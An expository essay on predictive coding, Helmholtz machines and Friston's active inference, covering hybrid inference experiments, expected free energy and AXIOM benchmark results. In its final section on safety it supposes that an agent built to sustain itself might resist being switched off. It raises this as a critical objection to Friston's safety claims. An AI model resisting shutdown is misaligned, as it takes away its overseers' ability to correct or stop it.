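Tschantz and colleagues combined the two approaches in a predictive coding network. It had an input layer of 784 pixels, two layers of 500 units and a top layer of ten units, one for each digit, with separate weights for the upward and downward connections. An upward pass set the initial estimates in every layer, and up to 100 iterations of ordinary predictive coding then refined them. The downward weights learned from the prediction errors that remained, while the upward weights learned to predict the refined estimates, so that later initial estimates would be closer to the final ones. The upward weights therefore learned from real images, unlike in wake-sleep.

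The researchers tested the network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With 100 iterations per image, the hybrid and standard predictive coding classified the digits about equally well. With 25, the standard version's accuracy declined as training went on. With ten, the standard version failed to learn at all, while the hybrid was almost unaffected.

In another test, iteration stopped once the average squared prediction error fell below 0.005. By the end of training, the hybrid needed no iterations and recognised familiar digits in a single pass, much as a Helmholtz machine would. When the researchers switched to digits it had not seen, the number of iterations rose sharply. After training on only 100 images, the hybrid still classified well with iteration, but badly with its upward pass alone.

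But MNIST is an easy test, and the hybrid does poorly on harder images. Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Bidirectional predictive coding*, trained networks both to classify small colour photographs and to reconstruct them. The hybrid's classification accuracy was more than 45 per cent lower than that of their bidirectional network. The hybrid uses its upward weights only to set the starting point for the iteration, whereas the bidirectional network uses them to make predictions throughout, so each layer settles on a compromise between the predictions from above and below.

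Oliviers and colleagues also tested the bidirectional network on images of digits and clothing with missing pixels. It remained accurate with up to 80 per cent of the pixels missing, whereas networks with only upward predictions got much worse once more than half were missing. Dayan and Hinton had seen this advantage in mean-field methods. But the upward networks had been trained on complete images, and training them on incomplete ones might have narrowed the gap.

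It is less clear that these combinations work in large networks. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) examined a small convolutional version of the bidirectional network and found that downward predictions contributed less than 1 per cent of the total energy. At that setting, the network worked almost entirely in one direction.

*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) argues that neither combination changes its conclusions about how difficult scaling is. Iteration in a large bidirectional network is likely to be slow, because the energy falls steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization*, however, reports that better starting values let a network train with fewer inference steps than it has layers, using a comparable amount of computation to backpropagation.

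### What evidence from the brain could settle it

People can recognise many objects, and get the gist of a scene, within about 150 milliseconds. Tschantz and colleagues attribute this to the "feedforward sweep", the first wave of activity to travel up the visual system. According to Friston's 2005 paper, signals typically take about 10 milliseconds to pass from one cortical area to the next and about 100 to reach the prefrontal cortex. Neighbouring areas therefore have time for a few exchanges, but the whole hierarchy probably doesn't have time to settle. This is evidence that easy recognition relies on amortised inference.

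The activity that follows looks more like iteration. Friston cites recordings by Pack and Born from a motion area in monkeys. A neuron that responds to only a short stretch of a moving edge can't signal the whole object's direction, because it can detect only the motion at right angles to the edge. The neurons first responded to this partial motion, then shifted over about 60 milliseconds to the object's true direction. Friston also cites a study by Sugase and colleagues, in which neurons distinguished human faces from monkey faces first, and identities or expressions about 50 milliseconds later. Tschantz and colleagues add that recurrent activity increases when objects are ambiguous, partly hidden or degraded.

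*A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics* (2026) makes the stronger claim that inferring the features of natural images requires iteration, and that this explains how the firing rates and variability of neurons change over time.

The early and late findings together make a hybrid the most plausible option, but they don't show that the late activity minimises F. A recurrent recognition model like the one Dayan and Hinton tried would also improve its answer over several steps, without using a generative model. Showing that late activity fades as stimuli become familiar wouldn't help much either. The hybrid predicts this fading, but standard predictive coding also needs fewer iterations late in training, and Friston's theory already predicts smaller errors for stimuli the brain has learned.

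Experiments that interfere with feedback are more informative. Friston cites one in which researchers inactivated a higher visual area in anaesthetised monkeys. Neurons in lower areas then responded more strongly to stimuli in the surroundings of their receptive fields. Feedback normally suppresses these responses. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that top-down connections matter only for learning, so the basic Helmholtz machine is probably inaccurate as a model of the cortex in this respect.

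A more precise test would block feedback just after the first sweep, while an animal is identifying objects. If inference is purely amortised, accuracy should not fall. If it is a hybrid, accuracy should fall only a little for clear, familiar objects but a lot for hidden or unusual ones. If it is pure predictive coding, accuracy should fall for both kinds of object.

Researchers could also look at what the upward connections carry. In Friston's scheme they carry errors, so their activity should fade once a higher area predicts the input correctly. In a Helmholtz machine they carry estimates, so their activity should last as long as the object is in view, however predictable it is.

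## Whether free energy can also govern action

A Helmholtz machine can lower the free energy F by improving its guesses or its generative model, but it can't change the data it is given. In Friston's later theory, an agent that can move can also lower free energy by changing what it senses until the observation fits the prediction. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak, Friston and colleagues, 2024) dates this step to the mid-2000s. Friston calls the resulting theory active inference. In it, perception and action serve one objective built from free energy.

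### Reflexes that fulfil predictions

In Friston's account, the brain moves an arm by sending a prediction of what the arm would feel like if it were already in its new position, rather than the muscle commands that many other theories propose. Sensors in the muscles signal that the arm is somewhere else, which produces a prediction error. A spinal reflex, like the one behind the knee jerk, then contracts the muscles until the error is gone.

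The squared-error form of F from the 2005 theory shows how this works. Suppose a hand is 10 centimetres from the body, the brain has a prior expectation that it is at 30, and the senses and the expectation both have a variance of 1. Perception alone settles on an estimate of 20, which is 10 from both the sensed and the expected position, so F is 100, ignoring constants. If a reflex then moves the hand to 20, the estimate rises to 25, the hand follows, and this repeats until both reach 30. F is then zero, because the movement has made the initially false expectation true.

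This works badly if the senses are too precise. If they were 100 times as precise as the expectation, the first estimate would be 10.2 centimetres and the reflex would have almost nothing to correct. Friston proposes that the brain avoids this by temporarily giving less weight to sensations from a limb it is about to move.

### Scoring a plan

Reflexes can fulfil a prediction about the next moment, but choosing a route means comparing observations that haven't happened yet. F can't do this by itself, because calculating it requires an observation. Active inference therefore scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, and favours plans with a low score. Write π for the plan, o for an observation it might lead to and s for the hidden state of the world. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split G into two terms:

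G(π) = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[KL[Q(s | o), Q(s | π)]]

E is the average over what the agent expects to happen under the plan. The distribution p̃ gives high probability to outcomes the agent prefers, so the first term is low when the plan is likely to produce them. The second term is the information gain, the divergence between what the agent would believe after the observation and what it believes beforehand. It is subtracted, so more information lowers G.

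Suppose a walker thinks a village is equally likely to be north or south. A muddy path leads to a signpost that is always right, and a dry path leads to one that is right 80 per cent of the time. The first sign provides 0.693 nats of information and the second 0.193. The walker prefers dry paths and doesn't mind which way the signs point.

| Preferred probability of dry, muddy | G for the muddy path | G for the dry path | Choice |
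|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.916 − 0.693 = 0.223 | 0.511 − 0.193 = 0.318 | Muddy |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511 | 0.357 − 0.193 = 0.164 | Dry |

Preferences and information are both measured in nats, and a nat of each counts equally in G. The walker's curiosity therefore depends on how strong its preferences are.

For longer plans, the agent adds up G over the steps. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) also reward the agent for gaining information about the model's parameters and about which of several candidate models is correct. Their simulated agent has to discover the rule behind "correct" choices among three coloured balls, and it sees a ball's colour only when it looks at that ball. Like a scientist choosing an experiment, it chooses where to look so that it can rule out as many hypotheses as possible.

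### The case for one objective

Friston's argument for a single objective starts from physics. Da Costa and colleagues divide the world into the agent's internal states, the external states, and a boundary between them made up of sensations and actions. They point out that the most probable internal states and actions also maximise the evidence for a model of how the outside world affects the agent. They call this a "tautology" and build the rest of the theory on it. Since F is an upper bound on surprise, one can describe both perception and action as lowering F. Learning also lowers F, but more slowly, first by adjusting the model's parameters and then, with more data, by changing its structure.

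The theory is attractive because it doesn't need separate principles for perception, reward and curiosity. Friston and colleagues add that "one cannot learn to be curious", in the sense that curiosity can't be trained as a habit. The value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes, so it changes as the agent learns, and no fixed mapping from observations to plans can capture it.

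This seems right for a network that sees only the current observation, but a network that also received the agent's beliefs or whole history could learn which observations would be informative. Others in the field are interested in trained shortcuts of some kind. *JAXbounce* (2026), a benchmark for active inference agents, for example, lists amortising active inference as future work.

### Where the curiosity comes from

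The theory has two quantities, F for the present and G for the future, so the claim of a single objective depends on how they are related. Friston's original argument was that an agent which minimises free energy must expect its plans to minimise it too. Otherwise it would choose plans that raised its free energy, which contradicts the premise. Because the future is uncertain, the agent has to minimise the free energy it expects.

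Millidge and colleagues accept that reasoning but deny that it leads to G. They constructed what they consider the natural extension of F, the "free energy of the future", and compared the two:

Free energy of the future = E[log Q(s | o) − log p̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy = E[log Q(s | π) − log p̃(o, s)]

The two expressions differ only in that the upper one uses the agent's beliefs after the observation and the lower one uses its beliefs before it. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, just as F is on surprise. G equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so it is normally below expected surprise. Seeking information therefore lowers G without tightening any bound.

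Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would avoid information, but this depends on how the preferences enter the model. If they apply directly to outcomes, as in the walker example, and Q is exact, the information terms cancel and the agent is indifferent to information. The walker would then take the dry path in both rows of the table. Either way, the curiosity in G comes from subtracting the information gain, not from extending F into the future.

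Friston's later work derives G differently. According to Da Costa and colleagues, the paths of a system's internal states and actions follow a Boltzmann distribution in which G takes the place of energy. In giving G its own derivation, they also in effect concede the main point, that G isn't simply F at a later time. Their result describes how certain physical systems behave, which doesn't give an engineer a reason to prefer G to other objectives. Millidge and colleagues propose one alternative, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants. This keeps the information gain and becomes F once the observation arrives. They don't object to using G in practice, and allow that a continuous-time version of the theory might justify it.

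### Preferences and reward

Another objection is that writing preferences as probabilities only renames reward. This is correct for the first term of G. One can turn any reward into a preferred distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The log probability is then the reward minus a constant, so minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected reward. Da Costa and colleagues say that active inference has no built-in reward function, but note that one can read the log probabilities as rewards.

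Friston replies that G scores beliefs, whereas the value functions of reinforcement learning score states of the world and so can't represent the value of resolving uncertainty. This distinguishes active inference from the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning, but not from all of them. Millidge and colleagues point out that researchers have often added information gain to a reward objective, and Da Costa and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that maximises expected utility plus information gain.

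The main remaining difference is that active inference fixes the trade-off between reward and information. Doubling every reward doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that only maximises reward, but it makes an active inference agent explore less. A designer who converts rewards into preferences still has to choose their scale, and therefore how much the agent explores.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

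If any system that persists can be described as minimising free energy, it is hard to see what observation could count against the principle. Wolfgang Stegemann makes this charge in a reader's comment on *AI and Agency*, an interview with Friston on the philosophy blog Brains. He says Friston compares the principle to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, a mathematical truth from which one derives testable models, and he thinks this shields the theory from scrutiny.

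Friston's distinction between the principle and specific models is reasonable. The claim that upward connections in the cortex carry prediction errors belongs to a specific model, and experiments could show that it is false. But if a model's failure doesn't count against the principle, its success can't count as evidence for it.

The mathematics and the range of systems it covers are also open to challenge. Miguel Aguilera and three colleagues, including Millidge, examined the principle in linear systems and published a technical critique. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, replied that the results were accurate but didn't undermine the principle. The derivation also can't establish whether a brain meets its assumptions.

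### A Helmholtz machine that selects its inputs

In *A Neural Network Implementation for Free Energy Principle*, Liu (2023) tried to add active inference to the Helmholtz machine. The machine had layers of 10, 8, 5 and 3 units, and its data were ten-beat rhythms in which each beat was a hit or a rest. A valid rhythm had to start with a hit and contain no isolated hits and no four rests in a row. Of the 1,024 possible patterns, 256 satisfy the rules as Liu lists them, so a random pattern would be valid a quarter of the time.

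In the first stage, Liu trained the machine on valid rhythms with the wake-sleep algorithm. Accuracy, the share of the machine's generated rhythms that obey the rules, reached 0.94 and stopped improving. In the second stage, Liu discarded any invalid rhythm that the machine generated during sleep, so that only valid ones trained the recognition weights. The more often the machine generated a valid rhythm, the more common that rhythm also became in the training data. After 200 rounds, accuracy was above 0.99.

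The rise shows that a Helmholtz machine can keep learning while its output reshapes its input, and that this loop can make its output more reliable. But the rise is weak evidence for active inference. The filter used the same rules as the test, so it helped the machine meet the test's criteria. The data also became easier to model because they moved towards what the machine already produced, and Liu didn't test the effects of the filter and the changed data separately. A machine that repeated one valid rhythm forever would score 1.0. Liu describes the remaining variety as satisfactory but gives no figure for it.

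Unlike Friston's planning agents, the machine also didn't compare possible actions or seek information. Liu's program did the selecting. The experiment is closer to the reflex, in which the input changes to fit the prediction, but here the prediction also had to pass an outside test.

### Where the two lines meet again

"Deep" active inference brings Friston's agents closer to Hinton's networks by replacing hand-written models with neural networks, often including a trained encoder like that of a variational autoencoder. An agent with such an encoder perceives in one pass, as a Helmholtz machine does, and then uses expected free energy (G) to plan. Friston doesn't object to the trained encoder, and grants at the start of the sentence about curiosity that "one can learn to infer". Da Costa and colleagues also list amortised inference among the ways an agent might work out the structure of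 its model.

Planning still requires a lot of computation. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes the computation usually required as prohibitive for real robots. Its robot learns a world model from data people collected, along with a more abstract model that lets it plan with abstract actions.

The two men also share an interest in "mortal computation". Hinton introduced the term in 2022 for computing in which what a machine has learned can't be separated from its particular hardware. Ordinary software is immortal, since it can run on another computer when the first one breaks. Hinton suggested that mortality might be worth accepting in exchange for very low power consumption. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) grounded the idea in the free energy principle and linked it to the boundary that separates an organism from its surroundings. Friston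 attaches more importance to mortality than Hinton did. In *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine*, Prakash and Friston (2026) criticize immortal software for being "under no pressure to adapt".

### Explicit models and deep learning

Friston advises building AI agents around explicit generative models and letting them learn the structure of those models. In *How Free Energy Shapes the Future of AI*, a Singularity podcast interview, he calls the pursuit of more data and more parameters "exactly the wrong direction".

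The agents in Friston and colleagues' 2025 paper, for example, use a model made of tables that give the probability of each observation in each hidden state and of each move between states. An agent learns by counting how often it infers each combination. It infers by message passing, updating the probabilities for each unknown using messages from the variables connected to it. From time to time, it checks whether a simpler model would explain the data better, without reprocessing the data.

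Tables grow quickly as problems get larger. One response, described in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026), is to stack copies of the same kind of model so that a sequence of events at one level becomes a single event at the next.

The best-documented results come from *AXIOM* (2025), by a team at VERSES AI, where Friston was chief scientist. AXIOM has built-in assumptions about objects. One part of its model groups pixels into objects, and others sort the objects into types, learn simple motions such as falling or bouncing, and predict what happens when objects meet. It adds components when its input contains something new and merges redundant ones every 500 frames. The team compared it with two deep reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple video games, with 10,000 steps to learn each. The table gives mean total reward over ten runs.

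| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |

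The standard version of AXIOM had a higher average than both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in two and lost to both in two. The paper says AXIOM was at least on a par in every game, but its figures for Cross and Drive contradict this. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It also updated its model faster, but BBF took less time per step overall because it does no planning.

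This is good evidence that the right assumptions about objects make learning faster, but weaker evidence for expected free energy. AXIOM's preferences are the game's rewards, and it scored higher on average without the information gain in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The team explains that curiosity led the agent to informative states that carried penalties. With only 10,000 steps, it also had little time to use what it learned.

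The games also suited AXIOM because the team had designed them with single-coloured objects and few interactions. The team acknowledged that people had engineered AXIOM's assumptions, and named Minecraft as a future goal. Four months later, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) reported in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that their deep learning agent, Dreamer 4, had obtained diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded data. The tests differ, since AXIOM had to learn from very little experience and Dreamer 4 learned much of what it knew from video. But deep learning has achieved much more in complex worlds, and Dreamer 4 also uses a world model, as Friston recommends.

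Work on explicit models continues on a smaller scale. VERSES AI later presented work on robots that operate without pre-training. Friston and colleagues' three-ball study was inspired by ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, but it addresses only part of that challenge, because the agent already knows how the game works and lacks only the rule for a correct answer. *JAXbounce*, published in October 2026, is intended to take active inference beyond low-dimensional problems, but it is a game resembling Pong, which deep reinforcement learning had mastered more than ten years earlier. In June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was ending its AI research for lack of capital and had accepted Friston's resignation. The decision to end the research reflects the company's finances more than the merits of active inference, but it removed one of the main groups trying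 to scale the method up.

### Whether such agents would be safer

Friston argues that safety follows from the objective. In the podcast, he says that an AI that ruins the world by pursuing a single goal, such as making paperclips, is "disallowed under the free energy principle", because the "whole point" of the principle "is sustainability". He and Prakash want to replace reinforcement learning with active inference, to produce agents that are "genuinely curious about, for example, other road users". The best objection is that nothing in the mathematics determines whose survival or preferences count. A designer could write a preference for paperclips into p̃, and the agent would then be curious about people only to the extent that they affected paperclips. An agent built to sustain itself might also resist being switched off. The podcast's host suggested that human inventions could break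 the constraints Friston relies on. Friston agreed that they could, especially if the environment changed too quickly, but he expected the market to help because "no one's going to buy" a harmful system.
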